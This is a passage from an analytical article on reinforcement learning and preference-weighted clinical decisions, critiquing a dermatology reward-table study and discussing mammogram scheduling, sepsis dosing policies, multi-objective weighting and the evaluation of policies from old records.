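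A model that is less certain when it is wrong is less likely to mislead a doctor. But the reinforcement learning model was less certain about nearly everything, and entropy can't show whether that was appropriate. That requires a test of calibration, which the paper does not report. The model may even have become underconfident. It was right on 78% of all images, but on half of them its entropy was at least 1.46 bits, which means that it gave its top diagnosis a probability of at most about 75%.

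A doctor can best tell which predictions to distrust when entropy is high on errors and low on correct answers. By this standard the supervised model looks better. Its median entropy was 0.83 bits higher on errors than on all images, compared with 0.35 bits for the reinforcement learning model. But for melanoma, the most important disease, the reinforcement learning model was more certain of its correct diagnoses than the supervised model was.

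The entropy measure also has a problem. Entropy is calculated from probabilities, but a Q-network predicts points, so the team must have converted its output, and they do not describe how. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which depends on the size of the points. It would turn predictions of 1 point and 0 points for two diagnoses into probabilities of 73% and 27%, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. If the dermatologists had multiplied every entry in their table by ten, the probabilities would have been 99.995% and 0.005%, with an entropy near zero. Both tables express the same preferences and lead to the same decisions. If the team used softmax, part of the change in entropy may therefore reflect the scale the dermatologists chose for their points.

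### The study with 89 dermatologists

A system that finds more melanomas is only useful as an aid if doctors make better decisions with it. Barata and colleagues recruited dermatologists through the International Society of Dermoscopy's mailing lists and social media, and 89 of them completed 613 online tests of ten images each between November 2022 and February 2023. For each image, the dermatologist chose a diagnosis and one of four actions (dismiss, monitor, treat locally or excise), then saw the probabilities from one of the two models and answered again.

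| | Unaided | With supervised model | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Optimal management | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Melanomas the doctor would excise | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

*Skin cancer diagnosis* (2023), a press release from MedUni Vienna, which led the work, reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 12%, a figure that has been widely repeated. This is a gain of 12 percentage points over diagnosis with no help at all. The supervised model, which used no reward table, gave a gain of 7.3 points, so the advantage of reinforcement learning over it was 4.6 points. For management, the advantage was 3.6 points, and the confidence intervals overlap considerably (58.0% to 65.3% with the supervised model and 61.7% to 68.9% with reinforcement learning).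 The release also describes reward tables as including the patient's perspective, although only physicians supplied preferences for the study.

The order of the answers makes the 12 points harder to interpret. The dermatologists always answered first without the AI, so their second answer had the benefit of another look at the picture as well as the AI's help. A group that looked twice without AI would have shown how much of the difference came from the second look. This does not affect the comparison between the two models, because help from either model always came with the second answer.

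The choice of images affects that comparison. Every test contained two melanomas, three moles and one example of each other diagnosis. Melanomas therefore made up 20% of the images, compared with 11% of the full test set and less than 1% of the lesions in the patient records the team later used. Readers recognised 14.5 percentage points more of the melanomas with the reinforcement learning model than with the supervised one. With melanomas at 20% of the images, that gain accounts for about 2.9 points of the 4.6-point difference in the overall rate of correct diagnoses. If 1% of the lesions had been melanomas, it would have contributed about 0.15 points, and errors on moles would have had far more influence. Dermatologists who took the test several times could also have noticed how common melanoma was and become more willing to diagnose it.

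The share of optimal decisions is also an odd measure for a study about unequal errors. It counts a dismissed melanoma and an excised mole as equally wrong, which the reward table was meant to avoid. Scoring the dermatologists' decisions with a table of rewards for each action would probably have shown a larger benefit, since the biggest improvement was in melanoma.

The dermatologists might also have misread the Q-network's probabilities. These already incorporated a preference, as the outputs of weighted training do, so a dermatologist who added the usual extra caution would have counted the seriousness of melanoma twice.

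### Thresholds against rewards

The last part of the study comes closest to a fair comparison of thresholds and reinforcement learning. Barata and colleagues asked 12 dermatologists with long experience of skin tumours to state both thresholds and rewards for three scenarios, and 10 gave complete answers. The team applied the thresholds to the supervised model's probabilities and used the rewards to train new Q-networks. The baseline was a "naive" system that chose the treatment for the supervised model's most probable diagnosis.

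In the first scenario the system could only excise or dismiss. The team ran it with each expert's own preferences and averaged the results.

| | Naive | Thresholds | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant or precancerous lesions excised | 78.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Melanomas excised | 68.4% | 85.4% | 82.5% |

The difference between thresholds and rewards for melanoma was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). This is expected because the two methods are equivalent for one-step decisions, and Barata and colleagues describe both as ways of moving the operating point. They graph the rates of unnecessary excision without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say exactly how close the two methods were.

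The second scenario covered all seven diagnoses and added local therapy, such as a cream, which was the best choice for the precancerous condition. Here the team used the median of the ten experts' answers. Of the 307 lesions that needed treatment, the naive system mismanaged 67 (21.8%), the reward-based system 41 (13.4%) and the threshold system 16 (5.2%). The difference between the last two is too large to be chance.

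The 5.2% does not include harmless lesions that were removed unnecessarily, so it is not enough to show that thresholds are better when there are more than two actions. A system could mismanage very few malignant lesions by treating almost everything. The threshold system could also order an excision for cancer at either of two checks before it considered anything milder, and the experts' thresholds may have been more cautious than their rewards. Still, the reward-based system was supposed to balance several actions at once, and in this scenario it chose the wrong treatment for 25 more patients with a malignant or precancerous lesion. That is at least a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning handles complicated choices better.

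The third and hardest scenario concerned people with many moles. Doctors often photograph these patients repeatedly so that they can remove any lesion that changes. The data came from a university department and a private practice in Vienna and covered 7,375 lesions from 524 patients, with a median of 12 lesions each. Only 55 lesions were melanomas, all either confined to the top layer of skin or less than 0.8 mm deep. For each lesion, the system could choose dismissal, monitoring or excision.

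| | Melanomas excised (of 55) | Patients who would lose more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 (9.1%) | 2 |
| Median thresholds | 14 (25.5%) | 13 |
| Lowest thresholds | 27 (49.1%) | 98 |
| Rewards | 34 (61.8%) | 23 |

The reward-based system would also monitor 11 of the other melanomas (20%) and dismiss the remaining 10. The experts considered short-term monitoring acceptable for such slow-growing tumours, though not ideal, and gave it only a moderate penalty. The drawback was that the system would monitor 3,045 benign lesions (41.6%), nearly six per patient. It might still have reduced the clinic's workload, because the treating dermatologists had apparently chosen all the benign lesions for monitoring.

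### Why did rewards win the third scenario?

The third result is the paper's best evidence for reinforcement learning. Compared with the lowest thresholds, the reward-based system excised seven more melanomas and left far fewer patients with several unnecessary scars. Moving a threshold does not normally improve both at once, so this system was probably better at telling melanomas from moles.

The experiment had only 55 melanomas, so the 95% confidence interval for 34 of 55 is wide, from about 49% to 73%. The second column of the table is also an incomplete measure of harm. A system that removed exactly three benign lesions from every patient would get the best possible score, zero, despite performing 1,572 unnecessary excisions. Still, the gap between 34 and 14 melanomas is large enough to need an explanation.

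One possible explanation is planning. Barata and colleagues treated all of a patient's lesions as one sequence and trained the program to maximise the patient's total reward. But the experts' table gave points for one lesion at a time, so a patient's total is just the sum over the lesions.

Excising one lesion does not change the diagnosis or image of the next, so the program should choose the best action for each lesion separately, as it should for unrelated patients. Wang and colleagues define cost-sensitive classification as the setting in which decisions do not affect later cases, and the third scenario fits that definition. Planning ahead therefore has no benefit here, even though the program worked through all of each patient's lesions.

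The system's decisions would have affected one another if the experts had made the penalty for unnecessary excisions rise with their number. Suppose the penalty were 1 point for each of the first three in a patient and 3 points for every further one. The system could then score higher by reserving excisions for the most suspicious lesions, provided it kept count of those already made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) connects decisions more crudely. The next case is still the next one in the data, but a training sequence ends as soon as the program misclassifies a case from a rare group, so the program loses any rewards from the rest of the sequence. Barata and colleagues mention neither rising penalties nor an early end of this kind.

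Sorting each patient's lesions by probability of malignancy did improve the program's performance, probably because it made training easier. If the next lesion resembles the current one, the program can predict the next one's value more accurately, and random variation in future rewards interferes less with learning. An ideal learner would choose the same actions whatever the order of the lesions, so the improvement doesn't show that the program was planning.

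The reward-based system had two other advantages, either of which could explain why it was better at recognising melanoma. The first was that it trained on patients from the same two clinics as the test patients. The team used cross-validation, dividing the 524 patients into 20 groups, training the program on 19 and testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this until every group had served as the test. In each round, the program learned from about 498 patients, with around 52 early melanomas among them, before being tested on patients it had not seen. The threshold system used the supervised model, and the paper reports no further training of that model on the Vienna patients.

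Such practice could matter a lot, because the naive system excised 68.4% of melanomas in the first scenario but only 9.1% in the third. Early melanomas can look a lot like moles, and the supervised model had evidently learned too little about them. Recalibrating its probabilities might not have been enough, because fewer than one in a hundred of these lesions were melanomas, so accurate probabilities would mostly have been low. The model needed to learn to tell early melanomas from moles, and the Q-network's training gave it a chance to do that.

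The Q-network's second advantage was that it could compare a lesion with the patient's others. Dermatologists do this to find the "ugly duckling", a lesion that differs from the rest. As *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* explains, a lesion with suspicious features is less worrying if the patient has many like it than if all the others look benign. Barata and colleagues gave the Q-network this information by dividing each number that described a lesion by that number's average across the patient's lesions. For example, a melanoma score of 6% becomes 3 if the patient's lesions average 2%, and 1 if they average 6%. Their paper describes no such step for the threshold system, which judged every lesion by itself.

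Other researchers have added context without reinforcement learning, with slight to substantial gains. In *A Clinically Inspired Approach for Melanoma classification* (2021), a pair of supervised networks had an AUC of 0.935 without information about ugly ducklings and 0.940 with it. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) reports a larger effect in models built from decision trees. Its measure is the area under the high-sensitivity part of the ROC curve, which is at most 0.2. The score rose from 0.150 to 0.164 when the researchers added measurements relative to the patient's other lesions, along with some other features. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* describes a competition with more than 900,000 images, after which a model that used the patient's other lesions did better than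 an earlier published method.

These gains are too small to make context the obvious explanation for the increase from 14 melanomas to 34. Training on the right patients may well have contributed more. To find out, someone would have to retrain the supervised model on the same 19 groups each time, with the same numbers relative to the patient's average, and multiply its probabilities by the experts' median rewards. If that system also excised about 34 melanomas with as few unnecessary excisions, reinforcement learning would have added nothing. Running it with and without each of the two advantages would show how much each contributed. Barata and colleagues did not report these comparisons, so the third result supports their complete system but not reinforcement learning in particular.

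### What did the reward table contribute?

Barata and colleagues report in their methods that they tried other reward tables, which made only minor differences or led to worse results than the original. This is puzzling and raises a question about the whole approach, which is meant to adapt AI to human preferences. If dermatologists double the penalty for a missed melanoma, the system should excise more lesions.

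There are some harmless explanations. The changes may have been small, or of a kind that should not affect decisions, such as doubling all the points. "Worse" may also mean lower on a general measure such as average accuracy. A very cautious doctor's table ought to produce more false alarms and therefore lower accuracy, which would be a success by that doctor's standard. The fair way to judge each table is to add up the points its system earns under that table and compare the total with what other systems would earn under the same table.

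A less comfortable explanation is that the Q-network did not follow the reward table closely. The Huber loss could cause this, because it limits the influence of large penalties. The first scenario, in which the team used each expert's preferences separately, offers weak evidence for this explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the share of melanomas excised was 21 points wide with thresholds (74.7% to 96.0%) and 14 points wide with rewards (75.7% to 89.3%). If these intervals reflect the differences among the ten experts, as seems likely, the experts' rewards changed the system's behaviour less than their thresholds did.

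Perhaps the experts agreed more about rewards than about thresholds. With two actions and two groups of lesions, each expert's four rewards imply a single threshold. The paper does not compare this threshold with the one the same expert stated, although doing so would be easy. If the implied thresholds varied as much as the stated ones, the Q-network must have reduced the variation.

The first experiment also lacked a control Q-network trained with the same reward for every correct answer and the same penalty for every error. Without it, it is unclear how much of the rise in melanoma sensitivity from 61.4% to 79.5% came from the dermatologists' table and how much from the additional round of training. The table probably mattered. The supervised model had been trained with extra weight on rare diagnoses, and the paper mentions no such weights for the Q-network. With equal rewards, a network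 that learns mostly from moles should become less inclined to diagnose melanoma, but this one became more inclined to. One more training run, with equal rewards and penalties, would settle the question.

### Later work

No independent replication or detailed critique of the study seems to have been published by late 2026. The closest follow-up is *gPSRM* (2024), which also applied deep Q-learning to skin images from the 2018 competition that supplied the 1,511 test images. It changed how the program stores and reuses past decisions so that rare diagnoses are better represented, and raised accuracy from 88.2% to 91.4% in one version and from 87.9% to 92.8% in another. But it offers little evidence about human preferences, because its rewards came from the data instead of from clinicians and plain accuracy weights all errors equally.

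A supervised model called PanDerm offers a more informative comparison. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, trained it on more than two million unlabelled skin images, then on the seven diagnoses, and tested it on the same 1,511 images. Kittler and Tschandl, who had helped write the 2023 reward table, were co-authors. PanDerm had no reward table, yet its sensitivity was 87.2% for melanoma and 86.0% for basal cell carcinoma. Its average sensitivity over the seven diagnoses was 80.4%, slightly above the reinforcement learning model's 79.2%.

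Yan and colleagues showed the model rare diagnoses more often during training, which shifts the balance between types of error much as giving those diagnoses extra weight does. Some of the model's sensitivity to melanoma could therefore come from a different operating point. But the 2023 supervised model was also trained with extra weight on rare diagnoses and detected only 61.4% of the melanomas, so most of the improvement probably came from a better model.

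PanDerm also helped doctors about as much as the system with the reward table. Yan and colleagues used the same website and the same mix of ten images, and readers again answered first without help. With PanDerm, the 41 readers improved from 69% to 80% correct overall, and from 69% to 83% on melanomas. Their skill varied, and the least experienced gained 17 points, compared with 6 for the most experienced. The 2023 readers were all dermatologists, so the two studies cannot show which system is the better aid, but they do show that doctors can gain 11 or 12 points on this test with or without a reward table. The two approaches could also be combined by applying a dermatologist's rewards to PanDerm's probabilities.

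In another experiment, Yan and colleagues used context without reinforcement learning. Their system used whole-body photographs to flag lesions that differed from the patient's average, and combined this with two other checks. It detected malignant lesions in 79 of 80 patients and recommended 3,498 lesions for closer examination, while the staff who originally screened the photographs had recommended 8,913. This makes it more plausible that supervised learning could achieve much of the success in the third scenario of 2023.

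All of these experiments used stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on the result. That is typical of the field. In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) looked for studies that measured more than technical performance and found 33, 20 of them under experimental conditions. Only one reported directly what happened to the treatment of real patients. In that study, doctors who used AI would have removed 84 of 190 benign moles instead of 104, and still detected every melanoma. Ocker-Serger and colleagues count this as a 19.2% reduction in unnecessary excisions. A trial of that kind, with one group of doctors using a reward-based system and another using the same model with a well-chosen threshold, would answer the question Barata and colleagues raised in 2023.

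## When one decision changes the next

A threshold applied to today's risk is enough when the decision does not affect later ones. In the skin cancer study, excising one lesion left the next one unchanged, even in patients with many moles. But a drug that raises a patient's blood pressure at noon changes which dose is right at four o'clock, and a woman told to come back in three years will have no mammogram next year, when a tumour might have become visible. Researchers developed reinforcement learning for sequences of decisions like these.

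### Looking one step ahead

One version of the invented reward table gave monitoring a fixed number of points. In practice, monitoring means checking the spot again, perhaps after three months, and deciding then. Suppose a spot has a 15% probability of being melanoma and is otherwise a mole. The table gives excision an expected reward of −0.10 points and dismissal +0.10, so a doctor who must choose between them today should dismiss it. But suppose 80% of melanomas and 10% of moles will visibly change within three months, and the second visit and the delay together subtract 0.3 points.

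To value monitoring, the doctor works backwards from the second visit. About 20.5% of such spots will have changed. Of these, 59% are melanomas, so the doctor will excise them, for an average of 2.51 points. The other 79.5% will look the same. Only 4% of these are melanomas, and dismissing them earns 0.77 points on average. Monitoring is therefore worth

−0.3 + 0.205 × 2.51 + 0.795 × 0.77 = 0.83

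which is far better than either excision or dismissal today. This sum is an instance of the Bellman equation, on which Q-learning rests. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the best action available afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the patient's present state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count (1 in the example). With a single decision, the second term disappears and only the reward table is left.

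With these numbers, immediate excision is the best choice only above a 39% probability of melanoma, instead of 17%. If half of the patients never come back, and their spots are in effect dismissed, monitoring is worth less and the threshold falls to 20%. The doctor considers a missed melanoma equally bad in all three cases. When another decision will follow, the threshold depends on what is likely to happen next as well as on the cost ratio.

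Sequences of decisions can also involve a trade-off between early and late rewards. Frommeyer and colleagues note that a treatment with no immediate benefit, once combined with a second drug, may suit a patient better than a single treatment that works at once. A rule based only on results at the next visit would reject the treatment with the delayed benefit.

### Scheduling mammograms

In January 2022, Adam Yala and colleagues published Tempo, a system for scheduling breast screening, in *Nature Medicine*. Guidelines usually give all women of a certain age the same screening interval. Tempo instead recommends an interval for each woman, from six months to three years in six-month steps, and revises it after every mammogram. It relies on Mirai, the team's earlier model, which estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram.

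The hospital records showed each woman's risk only on the dates when she actually had a mammogram. To simulate other schedules, the team first trained a network to predict how a woman's risk estimates would develop, and used it to fill in the missing dates. They then trained the screening policy, a second network, to maximise

reward = λ₁ × early detection − λ₂ × screening cost

The screening burden is the average number of mammograms a year. According to Yala's code page for *Tempo*, early detection is the number of months between the recommended screening date and the actual diagnosis, and it counts only if the recommended date comes after the woman's last negative mammogram. In an example in Yala's lecture *Seeing into the Future* (2022), a woman at rising risk has four mammograms at six-month intervals, and her cancer is found six months sooner. A low-risk woman returns after three years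 and has two mammograms, with no change in detection.

The user expresses a preference by entering the weights λ₁ and λ₂ with the risk estimate, for example 0.9 for early detection and 0.1 for cost. The network was trained on many pairs of weights and learned to predict early detection and cost separately for each interval. If an action found under one pair of weights scores better under another pair, the training method, envelope Q-learning, uses it there too. A clinic can therefore change its preference without retraining the system, which was not possible with the ordinary Q-network in the skin cancer study.

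The team trained Tempo on data from Massachusetts General Hospital and tested it on data from other patients there and at Emory in the United States, Karolinska in Sweden and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. MIT News reports in *Seeing into the future* that at Karolinska, Tempo detected cancer earlier than annual screening would have, with 25% fewer mammograms. At Massachusetts General, it recommended roughly one mammogram a year and detected cancer about four and a half months earlier. These gains are all simulated. Tempo also did better with Mirai than with a less accurate clinical risk model, so some of its success comes from the risk estimates rather than the planning.

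The early detection figures assume that screening can find a cancer up to 18 months before its actual diagnosis. Tempo still outperformed current guidelines when the team assumed six or 12 months, but the true figure varies from tumour to tumour. The cost term is a more serious weakness for anyone who wants to express a preference, because it counts only mammograms, not false alarms or other harms. MIT News cites a meta-analysis of three randomised trials that put overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, at 19%. Tempo's reward treats finding such a cancer six months earlier as a benefit. Tempo lets a clinic set any balance it likes but doesn't help it decide which is right, and in his lecture Yala lists preference elicitation among the things still missing.

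Changing the goal can change a screening schedule a great deal. *A multi-objective constrained POMDP model for breast cancer screening* (2022) plans screening when the doctor cannot directly observe a woman's true state of health. In one worked case, a high-risk woman who never develops cancer has her first mammogram at 40 under every policy. Her second is at 57 if the goal is to minimise her lifetime risk of dying of breast cancer, but at 64 if the goal is to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The gaps are so long because the budget is tight, at an average of $850 per patient.

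Planning a screening schedule does not require reinforcement learning. In *An optimization framework to guide the choice of thresholds*, Brentnall, Atakpa and colleagues (2023) divide women into risk groups with different screening intervals. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose the groups that minimise expected advanced cancers within the available resources. This produces several thresholds that a clinician can read off a page. Tempo can respond to changes in a woman's risk as well as to its current level, but only a comparison on the same women would show how much that adds.

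### Sepsis and a reward for survival

The best-known attempt to plan treatment in this way concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and must keep adjusting both. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a dosing policy from past cases. The system analysed the records of 96,000 patients in the United States, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

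The value of a treatment in this system ran from −100 to +100 and stood for expected survival at 90 days. If a survivor counts as +100 and a death as −100, and later rewards are not reduced, a patient with survival probability p has an expected value of

100 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 200 × p − 100

so an 80% chance of survival is worth 60 points. Everyone wants the patient to live, and hospitals record deaths reliably, so survival was an obvious choice. But a patient who goes home well then earns the same 100 points as one who survives on dialysis, and a gentle treatment earns no more than a harsh one with the same death rate. Frommeyer and colleagues list tolerability, ease of compliance, cost and quality of life among the things a reward limited to survival leaves out.

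Other systems of the time rewarded more than survival. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies, 16 of them about drug doses. One system, by Prasad and colleagues, decided every ten minutes whether to take a patient off a ventilator. It lost points for each additional hour of ventilation and gained them if the patient's vital signs and laboratory results were steady and normal afterwards. The designers based these goals on a protocol from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. To define a reward of this kind, designers have to decide how many hours on a ventilator count as much as one unstable reading, and a protocol written for doctors does not normally contain that number.

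### Putting weights on several outcomes

The simplest way to combine outcomes is a weighted sum. Suppose plan A scores 0.8 on survival and 0.5 on quality of life, while plan B scores 0.7 and 0.8. If survival has weight w and quality of life has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

Plan A: 0.8 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.3 × w

Plan B: 0.7 × w + 0.8 × (1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.1 × w

The two plans are equal at w = 0.75, where a point of survival counts three times as much as a point of quality. A patient who gives survival more weight than that should have plan A, and one who gives it less should have plan B. The break-even weight is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), the loss of quality under plan A divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in survival. This has the same form as the decision threshold, harm / (harm + benefit).

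Wahed's *Optimizing DTRs via threshold utility analysis on quality adjusted survival* applies a similar idea to dynamic treatment regimes (DTRs), which are rules for adjusting staged treatment to the patient's progress. The best regime depends on the toxicity and cost of the treatments as well as on the patient, so an analyst can look for the point at which the recommendation changes. The doctor then often doesn't need to ask the patient for an exact weight. For example, if plan B is best whenever survival gets between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight, a patient who is sure that survival deserves about half should have plan B.

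A weighted sum cannot represent every reasonable preference. If we add a plan C that scores 0.74 on survival and 0.62 on quality of life, it is better than plan A on quality and better than plan B on survival, but at every weight either A or B has a higher weighted sum. A patient who wants the longest life available with a quality of at least 0.6 would choose plan C, but no value of w would lead to that recommendation. This patient needs a rule with a minimum standard for quality, much as the breast screening models have a maximum budget.

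The scale of each outcome matters too, because the same weights represent a different preference if a programmer measures early detection in years instead of months. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires comparable scales for all outcomes before weighting them.

### Estimating each patient's weights

In Tempo, the user supplies the weights. Statisticians have also built methods that estimate the weights from a patient's answers to a questionnaire and use them to plan treatment.

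Zhong, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Survival Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning to Evaluate Tailoring Variables*, call their version SAPP-Q-learning. It deals with two treatment decisions, and scores each stage by

U = Qu + w × (S − Qu)

where S is the number of days survived and Qu is the same number multiplied by the average quality of life, from 0 to 1. With w = 1, every day counts in full, and with w = 0, only quality-adjusted days count. Suppose one treatment offers 300 days at a quality of 0.5, and another 240 days at 0.8. Their quality-adjusted totals are 150 and 192 days, so the second is better at w = 0 and the first at w = 1. The choice flips at w = 0.41.

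The method estimates w from the patient's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, which it treats as signs of an underlying preference. It then works backwards, as in the monitoring example. It first predicts the score of each second treatment from the patient's history, then adds the best of these scores to the first-stage score and uses the total to choose the first treatment. It also adjusts for patients who leave the study before their survival is known.

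Zhong and colleagues tested this on simulated groups of 500 and 1,000 patients. The program chose the correct treatment at both stages for more than 78% of patients in one scenario and for 61% to 65% in a harder one. Guessing would do so for 25%. In the harder scenario, about three-quarters of patients would have done roughly as well on either second treatment, so many of the wrong choices must have made little difference. The simulated patients answered exactly according to the type of statistical model the program assumed, which real patients may not do.

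Zitovsky and colleagues generalised the idea in LUQ-learning, which handles any fixed number of decisions and outcomes. It multiplies the patient's estimated weights by the predicted outcomes of each treatment, and adds them up:

expected utility = (estimated weights) · (predicted outcomes)

Separating the two parts in this way assumes that, given a patient's history and questionnaire answers, the hidden preference adds no information about which treatment the patient received or how it turned out. The assumption fails if patients who care most about function also exercise more and the questionnaire does not capture this.

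The team modelled its simulation on BEST, a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain with an expected 600 or more patients at 12 US sites. Patients answer 12 either-or questions, rank three outcomes and rate their satisfaction with treatment. The table shows the average improvement over the treatments assigned in the simulated trial, with each outcome on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Method | 600 patients | 4,800 patients |
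|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.190 | 0.303 |
| LUQ-learning | 0.177 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.171 | 0.277 |
| Last satisfaction rating only | 0.116 | 0.341 |

With 600 patients, LUQ-learning gained 0.006 points over equal weights, which no patient would notice. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences would have gained only 0.019. Oddly, in the last entry in the table, with 4,800 patients, a program that optimised satisfaction ratings alone did better than one given the true weights. In another simulation, with eight decisions and 600 patients, the scores were 1.253 for LUQ-learning, 1.207 for equal weights and 1.302 for known weights, so the questionnaires captured about half of the possible gain. More decisions gave more opportunities to learn what each patient wanted. A patient with unusual priorities could gain much more than these averages. But the averages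 suggest that a clinic should check how much its patients' treatments would differ before it builds an elaborate system to personalise them.

LUQ-learning also offers two ways to act when the weights remain uncertain. In the example of plans A and B, if a patient's weight on survival is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the average weight of 0.8 favours plan A by 0.74 to 0.72. The "modal" policy picks the plan that is best for the largest share of the possible weights, which is also plan A, at 62.5%. The "robust" policy picks the plan with the better worst case, which is plan B, because it scores at least 0.70 while plan A could score as little as 0.68. Choosing between these policies is also a matter of preference, because it depends on how much risk to take with a patient's wishes.

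### Offering several nearly equal treatments

A set-valued policy gives the doctor every treatment that is nearly as good as the best, instead of a single recommendation, so it doesn't need to estimate the patient's weights. As Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) describe in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, the program learns Q-values for a single reward, such as survival, and keeps every action whose value is within a set tolerance of the highest. The doctor and patient then choose among them by side effects, invasiveness, cost or anything else the reward omits.

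Small losses can add up over a long treatment. If the doctor accepts an option 5% below the best at each of five decisions, and the losses multiply, the patient ends up with 77% of the best possible value. To guard against this, the method calculates the value of an action today by assuming that the doctor will make the worst choice from each later set. The sets it offers are therefore smaller than if each decision were considered alone, but the doctor can choose freely within them.

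This arrangement suits a hospital that has no agreed weights, and it lets people make the final choice. However, preferences can decide only between treatments that the program scores as nearly equal. Suppose the reward is survival and the tolerance is 5%. Plan A scores 0.8, so the cut-off is 0.76, and plan B, at 0.7, is left off the list. A patient who gives survival and quality of life equal weight would prefer plan B by 0.75 to 0.65 but would never be offered it. A tolerance of 15% would lower the cut-off to 0.68 and admit plan B, along with any other treatment that reduces survival as much but has no benefit to make up for it. Templin and colleagues also criticize the method for ruling out a choice that is worse on the main reward, however good the patient's reasons for it.

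### Judging a new policy from old records

All of these methods need a way to find out whether patients would do better under the new policy. Researchers can check a diagnostic model against pathology, but a treatment record shows only what happened after the dose the patient received, not what would have happened after a different one.

Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the AI would have chosen. This could happen if the AI's doses were better, but also if they made no difference. Suppose 100 patients are mildly ill, with a 10% risk of death, and 100 are severely ill, with a 40% risk, whatever dose they receive. The doctors' doses match the AI's for 80 of the mild cases but only 20 of the severe ones, because severe cases are unusual and require improvisation. Of the 100 patients with matching doses, 16 die, compared with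 34 of the other 100. The AI's doses appear to halve mortality, even though the dose has no effect on the risk of death in this example.

Analysts try to correct for this by comparing patients who were equally ill. But they can compare only the recorded signs of illness, and a doctor may have reacted to something nobody wrote down. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that nobody can verify that old records capture all such factors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians receive sepsis recommendations, describes the effect of treatment on any one patient as "largely unknowable" because the illness is so complex.

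A second difficulty is lack of overlap. One common approach is to find patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done, and to give more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. If doctors agree with the policy half the time and it makes ten decisions per patient, only one patient in 1,024 will have been treated according to it throughout. Even 96,000 records would contain about 94 such patients, and a few more or fewer deaths among them would change the conclusion about the policy.

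Researchers can instead build a simulator from the records, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is. The review by Liu and colleagues describes a study of blood sugar targets in sepsis, in which Weng and colleagues estimated how patients move from one state to the next and tested their policy on simulated patients. Estimated 90-day mortality fell from 31% to 24.7%. To calculate this, Weng and colleagues had to assume that patients would respond to the policy as earlier patients responded to their doctors, and that doctors could keep blood sugar within the recommended range. Liu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning still needed validation in real intensive care units.

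When the reward includes more than survival, deaths during treatment complicate the comparison of policies. A drug that saves the sickest patients can lower the average quality of life among survivors, because those patients are now among them. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, compare policies only on the patients who would survive under any of them. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out patients whose survival depends on which policy is chosen.

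Critics soon challenged the sepsis system. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) argued that the complexity of medical machine learning and the size of its data sets had let many researchers respond to rising costs and public demands for accountability with relatively little oversight. A month later, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published a fuller account of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Later systems refined the model more than the evidence that its advice helps patients. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three classes of vasopressor and makes a recommendation every two hours. Following the AI's advice would have raised the share of patients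 on vasopressors in the first two hours from 10.7% to 14.1%. The evidence for this advice is again that mortality was mostly lower when doctors had acted similarly, so the same objection applies.

One alternative is to ask experts which treatment is best. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose treatments from a two-dimensional grid, and the best choice was the one experts had scored highest for quality. This avoids the problem of unrecorded illness, but it can only show whether a policy agrees with experts, not whether it improves on them, which was the original hope.

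Screening schedules are easier to test on old records than drug doses, because a mammogram does not cause or prevent the tumour it looks for. Yala and colleagues could change the date of a mammogram in their simulation without changing the woman's cancer. They still had to guess when the cancer would have become visible, and Yala recommends in a lecture that prospective trials follow the simulations. For treatments, the strongest evidence comes from trials such as BEST, which assigns patients at random to a first treatment and then randomises most of them again according to how they respond. Because treatment is assigned by chance rather than by the doctor's impression of the patient, later differences between the groups can be attributed to the treatments.

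## Asking people how they weigh the errors

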